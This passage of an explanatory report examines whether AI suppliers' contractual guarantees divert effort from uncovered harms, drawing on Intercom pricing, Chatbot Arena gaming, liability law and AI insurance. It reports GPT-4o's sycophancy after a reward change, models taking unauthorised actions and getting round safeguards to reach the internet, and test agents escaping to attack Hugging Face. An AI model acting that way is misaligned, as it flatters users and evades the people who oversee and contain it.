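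Making workers responsible for their mistakes can also help. In Lazear's study, workers earned a fee for each car windscreen they fitted but had to redo any bad fitting at their own cost. Hong and colleagues also cite experiments in Kenya and India in which paying teachers for results improved the rewarded measures without harming the unrewarded ones.

But visibility doesn't always protect quality. PacifiCare published chlamydia screening rates, and they still fell. Predictable checks may protect quality only briefly. *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* (2025) examines inspections of American nursing homes as a problem of contracting out, where a buyer has to judge another organisation's work. The homes responded strongly to the inspections, but nearly all of the responses disappeared as soon as the inspections were over. An AI supplier could do something similar if it knew which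 week its work would be sampled.

### From clinics and factories to software firms

AI firms probably divert less effort from unrewarded work, mainly because most of their guarantees are weak. A doctor with a quarter of the practice's income at stake, or a factory worker who can earn an extra 40%, has a stronger incentive than a supplier facing a 10% credit on one customer's monthly bill. The doctors and factory workers also did the rewarded work themselves, whereas an engineer at an AI company may never hear about the credit.

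Neglect in a clinic also adds up from many small omissions, because a doctor has to order a cholesterol test separately for each patient, whereas an engineer can build a good response to distressed householders once for all of them. Diverting effort at a software supplier might therefore mean that one safeguard arrives six months late or never, while everything else stays the same. An average taken from clinics would not accurately describe a supplier that lost the safeguard or one that lost nothing.

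Medical work and software safeguards may also differ in how quickly they respond to a change in reward. Ho and colleagues found that when the British scheme stopped paying for some activities, recorded performance fell a median of 10.7 points below trend within a year. *Assessing the uptake of incentivised physical health checks* (2024) found that uptake of checks for people with serious mental illness changed immediately when payment stopped and again when it returned. A software safeguard would usually keep running after the reward for building it ended, although someone would still have to maintain it.

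Other differences suggest that AI suppliers would divert more effort than doctors. Doctors have professional training and meet the patients they might neglect, but an AI supplier may never deal with the householders its agent harms. Researchers can also study only the unrewarded work that somebody has recorded, such as cholesterol tests, and manipulation by true statements usually leaves no record. The factory experiment, which needed secret inspectors to detect the effect, suggests that poorly observed work may suffer most.

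When unrewarded work is recorded, a cautious estimate of the change over one to three years ranges from a small gain to a loss of about 5 percentage points. Individual tasks can do worse, as the cholesterol tests did. When hardly anyone checks quality, the factory results are consistent with anything from no detectable change to roughly double the error rate. These ranges describe results, not hours of work, and nobody has measured the same thing in a software firm.

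Suppose the energy company's agent currently responds well to 600 of every 1,000 distressed householders. A 5-percentage-point loss would mean 50 more people getting a poor response. For an ordinary uptime guarantee with small credits, the better guess is the lower end of the range, close to no effect. The upper end becomes more plausible if the supplier owes £1,000 for every factual error beyond the tenth, is close to that limit, has a fixed team, and knows that nobody checks the conversations for anything but factual errors.

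## Do AI developers put their effort where the definitions point?

Nobody appears to have measured an AI developer's safety work before and after it gave customers a guarantee. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026) compares a simulated market with and without AI insurance. Over 300 days, an average of 4.33 firms go bankrupt without insurance and 1.33 with it. But these are firms that use AI, and the comparison doesn't cover how much safety work developers do.

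The other evidence is indirect because it comes from public rankings and user ratings rather than contracts. Contracts show what a supplier stands to gain or lose, but not how its engineers respond. Developers also try to do well on rankings and ratings, and the results are better documented.

### Copyright cover that depends on filters

Microsoft promises to defend business customers who are sued for copyright infringement over the output of its Copilot assistants or Azure OpenAI, and to pay any settlement or judgment. To qualify, customers must have used the product's built-in guardrails and content filters (Microsoft, 2024).

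Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* lists the conditions. If the supplier of the energy company's agent had built it on Azure OpenAI, it would generally have to do five things to keep its cover:

1. Give the model standing instructions not to infringe copyright.
2. Test whether the agent reproduces other people's material, and deal with any significant copying that continues.
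3. Keep a report of the tests and give it to Microsoft if there is a claim.
4. Turn on a filter that blocks protected text.
5. Turn on a filter that blocks jailbreaks.

Customers normally get six months to meet a new condition. Anyone who makes a claim must show that they complied with all of them.

The conditions vary with who controls the safeguards. They don't apply to Copilots whose safety systems customers can't change. Customers of GitHub, Microsoft's platform for programmers, need only either block suggestions that duplicate existing code or comply with the licences that the tool cites. Customers whose applications generate images need the instructions and the tests but no extra filter, perhaps because Microsoft's filter for protected material analyses only text and code. This fits Priest's view that warranties leave each loss with whoever can prevent it more cheaply.

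Anthropic and OpenAI exempt their copyright indemnities from their liability caps, so copyright infringement is probably the harm from an AI's answers that could cost them the most under their own contracts. If contracts steer engineering at all, they should steer it toward preventing infringement.

Microsoft did build a tool for this harm. Shao (2024), in *GA release of Protected Material Detection in Azure AI Content Safety*, explains that the company introduced its protected-material filter because many customers were worried about infringement claims. Microsoft released a preview in November 2023 and made the filter a condition of cover for Azure OpenAI on 1 December. This is the best contract evidence that covered failures get more effort. But customers' worries could have led Microsoft both to promise cover and to build the filter, so the timing doesn't show that it built the filter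 to reduce its own payments.

Microsoft may also pay out less often than its promise suggests. Customers must have the right to use any material they give a Copilot. In Directions on Microsoft (2023), the analyst Cherry compared this condition to a "Get Out of Jail Free" card for Microsoft, because people often don't know whether they have that right, especially when it depends on exceptions such as fair use. The easier it is for Microsoft to refuse a claim, the less reason the promise gives it to prevent infringement.

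None of this shows where Microsoft found the engineers, so it can't settle whether the promise diverted effort from other harms. The promise's conditions could reduce some other harms too. A customer that turns on the jailbreak filter to keep its copyright cover also makes it harder for an abusive former partner to trick the agent into giving out an address. But the required tests check only for copied material. A small supplier that is Microsoft's customer and has one week for testing might spend it all on copyright and never test how the agent treats people in distress. The promise would then divert the supplier's effort, even if Microsoft's own engineers worked as before.

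### When silence counts as success

Some contracts pay the supplier for success instead of penalising failure. The software company Intercom charges businesses $0.99 each time Fin, its customer-service agent, resolves a conversation. Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes* describes two kinds of resolution. The customer can confirm that Fin's last answer helped, for example by writing "Ok thanks", or can leave without asking for more help, which Intercom calls an assumed resolution. When Fin works inside another company's helpdesk software, 24 hours of silence counts as an assumed resolution under Fin's terms.

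The incentive is much stronger than an uptime credit. Google Cloud keeps at least half of its monthly fee however long an outage lasts, while Intercom loses the whole charge for any conversation that Fin doesn't resolve. (It also charges for some other outcomes, such as a handover to staff that the business has planned in advance.)

If the energy company's agent worked on Intercom's terms, the supplier could charge for all of these conversations:

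- A householder who smells gas gets dangerous advice and replies "Ok thanks".
- A householder gives up in frustration and closes the window.
- A despairing householder gets a cruel reply and stops writing.
- A householder with a wrong answer telephones the company to complain. Intercom cancels a charge if the customer returns to the same conversation, but a phone call is a different one.

In Intercom's own helpdesk software, a conversation can count as resolved even though the customer asked for a person, if the business has set Fin to collect information first and the customer then stops replying. Under Fin's terms for other helpdesks, a conversation counts as unresolved if the customer asks for a person.

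The definition also gives the supplier a reason to make the agent guess. If Fin asks a clarifying question and the customer never replies, Intercom charges nothing, because Fin hasn't given an answer. Suppose 100 householders send unclear questions. If the agent asks each one what they mean, 70 reply and get a correct answer, and 30 never reply. The supplier earns $69.30. If the agent guesses, it gives 60 correct answers and 40 wrong ones, and 25 of those 40 people leave without complaining. The supplier earns $84.15, although it helped ten fewer people and misled 40.

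Spotting frustration also costs the supplier money. Intercom charges nothing when Fin detects that a customer is frustrated and passes the conversation to a person, but it can charge $0.99 if Fin misses the frustration and the customer leaves. Boeing had a similar reason to leave the airspeed feature off the 737 MAX.

Yet Intercom built frustration detection and turned it on by default. It also advises businesses to add their own rules for passing frustrated customers to staff, and lets them look up every conversation it charged for. A business that found many angry customers in those conversations would probably cancel. Intercom therefore has reasons to act against the incentive in its price, at least for harms that those businesses can see. The pricing creates a motive for diversion, but we can't tell whether any took place without data on how Fin behaves under a flat fee.

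### Climbing a leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, a public website that opened in 2023, ranks language models by popular vote. A visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and picks the better answer. The site converts the votes into scores, giving more credit for beating a strong opponent than a weak one. Developers want to rank highly because the press and the industry pay attention to the results.

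In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) used records of about two million votes, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They found that Arena allowed some developers to test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta privately tested 27 versions in one month before it released Llama 4. Google privately tested ten between January and March 2025, and no academic laboratory tested any this way.

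Each score depends partly on luck, so the best of several usually overstates how good a model is. To check this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. The researchers also simulated the advantage of submitting several versions, but they give inconsistent figures, about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another.

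Private testing shows that developers put effort into a measure that matters to them, but it needn't take much effort away from their other work. A developer can improve its score without improving its product, as some carmakers did when they lowered emissions only in the laboratory.

A training experiment in the same study is more useful for judging diversion. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of one small model for the same number of steps. They varied only the share of training examples that came from Arena, which replaced other examples such as mathematics, code and multilingual tasks. They tested each copy on 500 difficult Arena prompts, with another AI model as the judge, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

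| Share of training examples from Arena | Wins against a rival model on Arena prompts | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Training on Arena data more than doubled the model's success on Arena prompts and lowered its exam score. The comparison is good because the copies of the model were otherwise alike and the training budget was fixed, the condition under which the multitask model predicts the most diversion. The drop in exam score was still small, and it was larger with 30% Arena data than with 70%, so some of it may be chance.

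Neither test measured safety, and the model's exam score is a poor predictor of how it would respond to a despairing householder. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) reviews other research and concludes that rankings of this kind favour answers that seem helpful but do little to ensure that those answers are correct, honest or safe. If so, a developer that focused on training its model to win votes could neglect safety without losing its rank, but that doesn't show that safety got worse.

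Several members of Singh's team work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and believed Arena was showing its models to too few people. They disclose this, and their training experiment doesn't depend on whether Arena treated Cohere fairly. Researchers were still studying hidden testing in September 2026, when another group published *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026).

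### An update that users liked

In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, *sycophantic*, or too eager to please. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of how an update made a model more sycophantic. OpenAI trains its models with several *reward signals*, scores that make some kinds of answer more likely and others less likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

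That is close to diversion, but it happened inside the AI model. The signals shaped the same answers, so strengthening one reduced the influence of another. In the multitask model's terms, *k* was positive even if every employee kept the same job. The evidence is weaker than a controlled experiment because OpenAI changed several things at once and described its explanation as an early assessment. But OpenAI could compare the model's behaviour before and after the update, and nobody has been able to make a similar comparison for a contractual guarantee.

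Before OpenAI released the update, its tests of behaviour mostly looked good and people in a small trial liked the new version, but some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, although its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. It trusted the users' ratings over the testers' doubts, and later called this "the wrong call".

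The OpenAI tests that could stop a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users. Tests for false answers and deception served more to track progress. The list of blocking tests therefore worked somewhat like a failure definition. A model that failed one of them could be held back automatically, but a tester worried about something not on the list had to persuade colleagues to disregard good test results.

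In its first explanation, which users reposted as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Intercom's definition of a resolution has the same weakness, because it also relies on how the person reacts straight after the answer. Someone furious with a neighbour may be pleased with an agent that encourages the quarrel but regret the quarrel a week later.

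People were probably worse off for those few days, though OpenAI gives no estimate of the harm. OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy and promising to block future releases over behaviour problems, even when it can't measure them well. No customer contract required this. The episode is good evidence that a developer relying on a convenient measure can neglect a harm that nobody is measuring, but also that it may correct the mistake quickly once the public notices.

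### What company researchers publish

Published research offers a rough record of what developers study. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They searched titles and abstracts for words linked to risks in everyday use. They divided credit for papers written by people at several institutions among those institutions.

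| Subject | Company papers | University papers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 24 | 28 |
| Medicine | 9 | 53 |
| Finance | 9 | 36 |
| Misinformation | 8 | 53 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 7 | 15 |
| Influence on behaviour | 6 | 16 |
| Advertising and hiring | 5 | 16 |
| Copyright | 2 | 3 |

Together these subjects made up only 4% of the companies' generative AI papers and 6% of the universities'. No paper in either group dealt with addiction to AI systems or people's relationships with them.

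This is evidence of neglect, but the pattern is quite different from what we would expect if contractual guarantees determined what companies study. The large providers' researchers wrote most about accuracy, which the providers disclaim, and least about copyright, even though the providers promise to pay copyright claims. Corporate safety research also concentrated on aligning models and testing them before release, which customer guarantees hardly mention.

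Papers are a poor measure of engineering, however. Microsoft could build a copyright filter without publishing anything about it. Strauss and colleagues note that companies increasingly keep findings to themselves, and that developers faced nearly 30 copyright lawsuits. Those lawsuits give developers a reason to avoid publishing candid papers on the subject. A keyword search will also miss papers that describe a problem in other words.

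The count also can't show that companies moved effort away from uncovered harms. It includes papers from before and after Microsoft made its copyright promise in 2023, so a researcher could check whether company papers on other harms became rarer after the promise, compared with university papers. Strauss and colleagues didn't do this. They found that the companies' attention to bias had declined, but they attribute the companies' priorities to commercial motives in general and to a belief that future catastrophes matter most.

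### Safety work that no customer contract rewards

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. The delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the main reasons were to improve security for the model's weights (the numbers a thief would need to copy it) and to improve alignment.

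Anthropic also moved staff to work on harms that no uptime or copyright promise covers. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that dozens of technical employees had already left the teams that train and run its models to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and that more than 100 others were following. This is the clearest record of a developer moving effort between kinds of work. If any of the staff who had been running the models were working on reliability, the move shifted effort from a covered failure to uncovered harms.

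The company had commercial reasons not to do this. Amodei calls six weeks a very substantial delay, because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. In an earlier talk transcribed by CFR, he said that Anthropic held back its first Claude model for about six months because it wasn't sure the model was safe. These are a chief executive's claims about his own company, but the delay and the transfers were large enough sacrifices to count as evidence beyond his word.

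Safety can also benefit developers commercially. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, though one morning's trading isn't enough to establish why. Amodei says he tells new recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice. In the multitask model, investors, recruits and conscience all raise *s*, the reward for work on uncovered harms.

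Accidents raise it too. Amodei says that no incident prompted the November delay, but it followed several months of incidents. In September, Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after its models took unauthorised actions during security tests, and that OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks in August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames lax operational security and models willing to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI delayed training again in September after a model got around its safeguards to reach the internet. The incidents may well have persuaded Anthropic to set itself a higher standard, even if none directly caused the delay.

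All this rules out the simplest version of the worry, in which developers work only on failures they have promised to pay for. Guarantees could still divert effort, because a company can have a high *s* and still do less about uncovered harms than it would have done without its guarantees. It is also unclear whether Anthropic is doing enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomes the essay but argues that making the risks very small would take years of slower development.

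These harms also differ from those in the energy company's contract. Stolen weights and models that escape human control could be catastrophic, and they frighten developers, governments and the public in a way that a cruel reply to one householder does not. Moving engineers to security will do little for that householder, though better alignment might help if it makes the model kinder as well as more obedient. A developer's concern about catastrophe is therefore only weak evidence that it takes everyday uncovered harms seriously.

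### Other reasons for neglect

Developers could neglect these everyday harms for reasons unrelated to guarantees, most obviously competition. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes intense pressure on each company not to slow down alone. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, likewise warns that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. A developer rushing to release a model has less time to work on preventing manipulation and distress, whether or not it has promised 99.9% uptime.

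The prospect of paying damages in a lawsuit gives a company a reason to prevent harm, but it can also discourage the company from looking for harm. Strauss and colleagues note that detailed logs may reveal bias, privacy leaks or manipulation, which could help someone sue. A supplier might therefore prefer not to know, or at least not to record, how many distressed people its agent has answered badly.

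Some harms are hard to detect. OpenAI's testers noticed something wrong with GPT-4o but had no measure to support their concern, and Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline in the quality of Claude's answers in 2025. Sycophancy is difficult to score because an agreeable answer is often also a good one.

Suppliers may also lack the data to know which harms they are neglecting. When a business builds its own product on a developer's model, the developer may see little of what happens to that product's users. Strauss and colleagues note that Clio, Anthropic's privacy-protecting tool for studying conversations, covered people who used Anthropic's app but not those who reached Claude through another business. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study of 20 organisations in which few systematically checked whether their documented safety controls matched real-world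 results.

These explanations can all be true at once, but they predict different things.

| Possible cause of neglect | What a researcher should find if it matters |
|---|---|
| A guarantee | Work on uncovered harms falls after the supplier signs, compared with similar suppliers that don't |
| Competition | Work on them rises when rivals agree to slow down together |
| Fear of lawsuits | Companies keep fewer records of the harm, or study it without publishing |
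| Difficulty | Work rises after someone develops a good test |
| Lack of data | Work rises after the supplier gains access to conversations |

OpenAI's new sycophancy tests fit the difficulty explanation, although the embarrassment of withdrawing an update probably mattered too. So far, the evidence for each of the other explanations is about as good as the evidence for guarantees, except that the evidence for competition is better because so many people inside the companies describe the pressure themselves.

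Microsoft's copyright promise could help separate the effect of a guarantee from other causes, because it excludes free products, consumer products and custom-built Copilots. Competition, lawsuits and technical difficulty affect the excluded products too, to some extent. A researcher could ask a paid Copilot and a free one to reproduce the same protected passages, and then send both the same messages from people in distress. If the paid version copied less, that would suggest that the promise had led Microsoft to put more effort into preventing copying, the covered failure. If it also handled distress worse than the free version, and hadn't done so before the promise, that would suggest that Microsoft had diverted effort away from handling distress. But the two products may share a model and filters, in which case work on one would improve the other and the comparison would miss much of the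 effect.

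## Do liability law and insurers protect against the harms that guarantees omit?

A householder injured after following the agent's advice about a gas leak has no claim under the supplier's contract with the energy company, but can still sue. The prospect of lawsuits gives a supplier a reason to work on harms it never promised to pay for, and an insurer that would have to cover the damages may give it another reason.

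### Duties that a contract can't remove

A company is *negligent* if it fails to take reasonable care and so harms someone it had a duty to protect. *Product liability* makes a manufacturer responsible for injuries from a defective product, often without proof of carelessness. Both can apply even when the injured person has no contract with the company. An exclusive-remedy clause normally binds only the parties that agreed to it, so the energy company's promise to accept credits doesn't take away a householder's right to sue the supplier. The liability caps in OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms also don't limit what an injured outsider can recover.

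A contract can still determine who ultimately pays. If OpenAI had to pay damages to a householder, it could use its customers' indemnities to recover the money from the supplier that built the agent. The householder would be no worse off, but OpenAI would have less reason to prevent further injuries.

In the multitask model, backstop liability raises *s*, as conscience does. It therefore increases work on uncovered harms but doesn't change how much of that work the guarantee displaces.

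Negligence law can protect better because it sets a threshold of care. Suppose a court would accept two engineers working on dangerous replies as reasonable care. The supplier would then owe nothing for injuries that happen anyway, but could owe full damages if it kept only one engineer on that work. Moving the other to uptime work would rarely save enough in uptime credits to justify that risk, so the supplier should leave both where they are. This works only if the supplier knows roughly where the threshold is, which is still uncertain for AI agents.

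### Europe's new product liability rules

From 9 December 2026, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces its 1985 rules on defective products. An injured person doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The new directive counts software as a product, and its explanatory recitals confirm that this includes AI systems used over the internet (European Union, *Directive on liability for defective products*, 2024).

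A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe, so a supplier couldn't avoid liability just by telling householders to check the agent's answers. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for any harm the behaviour causes.

The directive covers death, personal injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. Psychological harm counts only if it is medically recognised. If the energy company also served households in Ireland, its customers could expect roughly the following.

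| Harm | Could the person claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| Bad advice about a gas leak injures someone | Yes, if the agent is defective |
| A cruel reply makes a despairing person worse | Only if it causes medically recognised psychological harm |
| True but selective statements steer someone to a dearer tariff | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| Someone who writes imperfect English gets worse answers | No, because discrimination alone isn't enough |
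| The agent gives an address to an abusive former partner | Not for the loss of privacy, but possibly for a later attack |

In the last case, the former partner's guilt wouldn't reduce the supplier's liability to the victim. People the directive doesn't cover may still have rights under other laws, such as data protection law.

The exclusion of financial loss matters for agents that handle money. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan leaves clients to bear the losses its AI agent causes, and the directive won't change that.

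A supplier might also argue that bad advice isn't a product defect. The recitals exclude information from the definition of a product, giving e-books and media files as examples. The better reading is probably that the agent is the product and its advice is part of how it behaves, but courts haven't yet applied the directive.

Under these rules, no contract can limit a company's liability to the injured person, but companies can still divide the cost among themselves. The energy company counts as a manufacturer if it puts its name on the agent. The supplier does too, and the developer of the underlying model may be liable for a defective component. A householder could claim the full amount from any liable company, which could then try to recover it from the others.

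The directive lets a manufacturer agree in advance not to recover money from a small company whose software it used. A small supplier that got this promise from the energy company would pay nothing if a householder sued the energy company alone. The directive therefore does more to ensure that victims are paid than to ensure that the cost reaches the engineers who could have prevented the harm.

Two other rules weaken the incentive. Products already on the market stay under the old rules, although a substantial update counts as a new product. In most cases, a manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Countries can remove this defence, within limits. Where it remains, it could help suppliers most with harms that nobody yet knows how to test for, which guarantees often omit.

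### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over harm unrelated to a customer's contract. In July, agents running on experimental OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack by hundreds of AI agents that lasted about two and a half days. It alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards while testing the models, missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told the company. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

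OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single out one company for a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The spokesperson added that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports since the attack.

California is suing OpenAI under its laws against unfair business practices and *public nuisance*, which here means conduct that endangers the public. It wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, pay civil penalties and give up any profits from unlawful practices. A private claimant usually has to prove a personal loss, but the state is suing on behalf of the public, so it can act on a danger spread across everyone who uses the internet.

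A court order to change practices would also affect engineering more directly than damages, which make a harm more expensive but let the company decide how to respond. A judge could require OpenAI to contain and monitor its test models in particular ways. OpenAI would then have a new list of requirements, and it might neglect whatever the judge left out.

It is too early to know whether the suit will change what OpenAI does. Much of the work its spokesperson described came before the suit, when the company already faced public embarrassment and the state's subpoenas. Part of the case concerns OpenAI's assurances about safety, which California calls misleading. If the state wins on that point, developers might make their assurances true or offer fewer of them.

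Europe has no obvious equivalent. A manufacturer isn't liable under the new directive if it proves it never put the product on the market or into service, which would exclude many accidents during testing. The European Commission proposed a separate law on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes how recent accidents have renewed the argument over who should pay when a system causes harm before release. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that one Green member of the European Parliament wants a new liability act to cover testing and development. A centre-right member replied that the EU's AI Act already provides a full set of rules.

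Other American lawsuits involve harms closer to those in the energy company's contract. Boone reports that at least eight other states are suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT harms children, gives dangerous medical advice and has coached people to kill themselves or others. Florida filed the first state lawsuit, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old. These are allegations, and OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT. But they show that a company can face serious legal claims over cruel or harmful replies that no customer guarantee mentions.

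### Where lawsuits fall short

An injured person must usually show that the system caused the harm, which is difficult when a conversation was only one influence on what happened, and harder still when a user commits a crime. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* describes a suit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI replied that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. A newer suit, reported in Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, alleges that ChatGPT gave a woman a plan to murder her husband. The people in danger in such cases never agreed to OpenAI's terms, so its contracts don't block their claims, but they still have to persuade a court that OpenAI had a duty to protect them.

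The European directive makes claims easier to prove. If a claimant shows that a claim is plausible, the court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence, including new documents that the company must create. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. When the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the harm. The company can then try to prove otherwise.

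Fear of lawsuits can discourage companies from keeping logs. The directive also makes it riskier not to keep them, but only where the law requires logs. A company that fails to keep those logs may face a presumption that its product was defective.

A company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a small supplier has £2 million, and its agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing £100 million of harm. The expected harm is £100,000 a year, but the supplier's own expected loss is only £2,000, because it would go bankrupt after paying the first £2 million. The supplier therefore has no financial reason to buy a safeguard costing £20,000 a year, even if it would remove the danger. Economists call such a company *judgment-proof*.

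Lawsuits are unlikely when a harm is spread over many people. If the agent's selective advice costs 100,000 householders £8 each, the total loss is £800,000, but hardly anyone will go to court over their share. Many won't know that they lost anything. People who get worse answers because of their English, for example, can't see what others received. A public authority can sue for them, as California is doing over the Hugging Face attack, but it first has to find out about the harm and decide that it matters enough to pursue.

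Legal risk is therefore greatest where a harm is severe, leaves evidence and has an identifiable victim. Bad advice about gas fits that description fairly well, but manipulation with true statements hardly fits it at all.

### Can insurers restore the motive for care?

Insurance can also weaken a company's motive to prevent accidents, an effect economists call *moral hazard*. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* by Cristian Trout examines when insurers can more than offset this effect. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance and would gain if governments accepted the argument. The article discloses this and states that AIUC did not pay for the research.

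Insurers can leave part of each loss with the policyholder, charge careful companies less, inspect companies' safeguards, or refuse coverage. They can also fund safety research. Trout compares how much care a company takes when insured with how much it would take uninsured, under the same liability law. Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts add more care than moral hazard removes.

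Suppose the law required the small supplier to insure against the full £100 million. Without the safeguard, a fair premium would be about £100,000 a year. If the insurer could check that the safeguard worked, the premium for this danger might fall almost to zero, so the supplier would willingly spend £20,000 on it. But if the insurer couldn't tell whether the safeguard was there, it would charge the same either way, and the supplier would lose even the £2,000 incentive it had before it was insured.

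The supplier also wouldn't buy this insurance voluntarily, since it would pay £100,000 to avoid an expected loss of £2,000. Trout cites evidence of the judgment-proof problem from pollution and other environmental harms, and a study in which compulsory insurance improved outcomes among drilling companies. Trout finds little sign that inability to pay is the main problem for the largest AI developers, and gives more weight to competition, overconfidence and the tendency to leave safety research to others.

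Trout thinks insurers can help least when products do small, frequent harm to the people who buy them, because those customers can complain or leave. Insurers can help most with catastrophes, which Trout defines as rare accidents costing more than $100 million, when the victims are outsiders who can't take their business elsewhere. Managers tend to discount disasters that may not happen while they are in the job, but insurers have to take them more seriously because European rules require insurers to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200.

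One of Trout's examples of such a catastrophe is a model that escapes during testing and commits major cybercrimes. Trout published this example in December 2025, seven months before the attack on Hugging Face.

A cruel reply to one of the energy company's householders is a small harm, so Trout's argument implies that insurers would do little about it. But the argument relies on customers to discipline the supplier, and householders aren't the supplier's customers. Everyday harms like this may therefore be too small to interest an insurer and get too little protection from the market.

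An insurer also has a financial interest only in losses it might have to cover. As Trout notes, the scope of liability determines what liability insurers can regulate. If nobody can sue over selective advice about tariffs, a liability insurer saves nothing by preventing it. Insurance can therefore strengthen backstop liability only where the law already imposes it.

### What an insurer's audit can find

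AIUC launched AIUC-1, the standard for its audits, in 2025 with requirements under six headings: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. They included outside testing for harmful answers, invented facts and unsafe use of tools. These requirements cover much more than an uptime promise does, and some of the tests concern harms that accuracy guarantees leave out.

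*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) explains why AI insurers need such tests. Insurers normally price a risk from records of past losses, but the length of task that AI agents can complete alone is doubling about every four months, so those records go out of date before they are much use. The report, which AIUC staff wrote with people from insurers, universities and AI companies, proposes using test scores to help set the price. It also recommends *red teaming*, in which testers try to make a system fail.

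These tests can find failures that random samples miss. Suppose one householder in 500 writes in distress, and the agent answers 5% of them cruelly. That is one cruel reply in every 10,000 conversations, so a monthly sample of 500 would usually miss it. A tester who writes 50 distressed messages has a 92% chance of getting at least one cruel reply. An insurer that required this test could alert the supplier to a harm that checks under its accuracy guarantee would almost never find.

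But the supplier could learn what the test messages look like and correct only its replies to them. It could also improve only during the tests, much as American nursing homes did during inspections. Trout and colleagues suggest regular testing and continuing assessment, which would help if the supplier couldn't predict the questions.

Many insurers may not yet be looking closely at how their policyholders manage AI risk. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of the underwriters at Lloyd's thought their policyholders managed it adequately. In a separate survey of businesses, only one in five had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The surveys covered different groups and used different questions, so the gap is only suggestive.

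Ordinary insurers are also unlikely to take on the catastrophes where Trout sees the most to gain. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, and Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses from failures at those companies for now. They think the most extreme risks, such as loss of control over an AI system, will need separate arrangements, possibly including government support and an insurer owned by the AI developers. In the 2025 article, Trout also favours a specialised insurer for catastrophes, but doubts that one will appear unless the law requires developers to insure.

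### Lessons from cyber insurance

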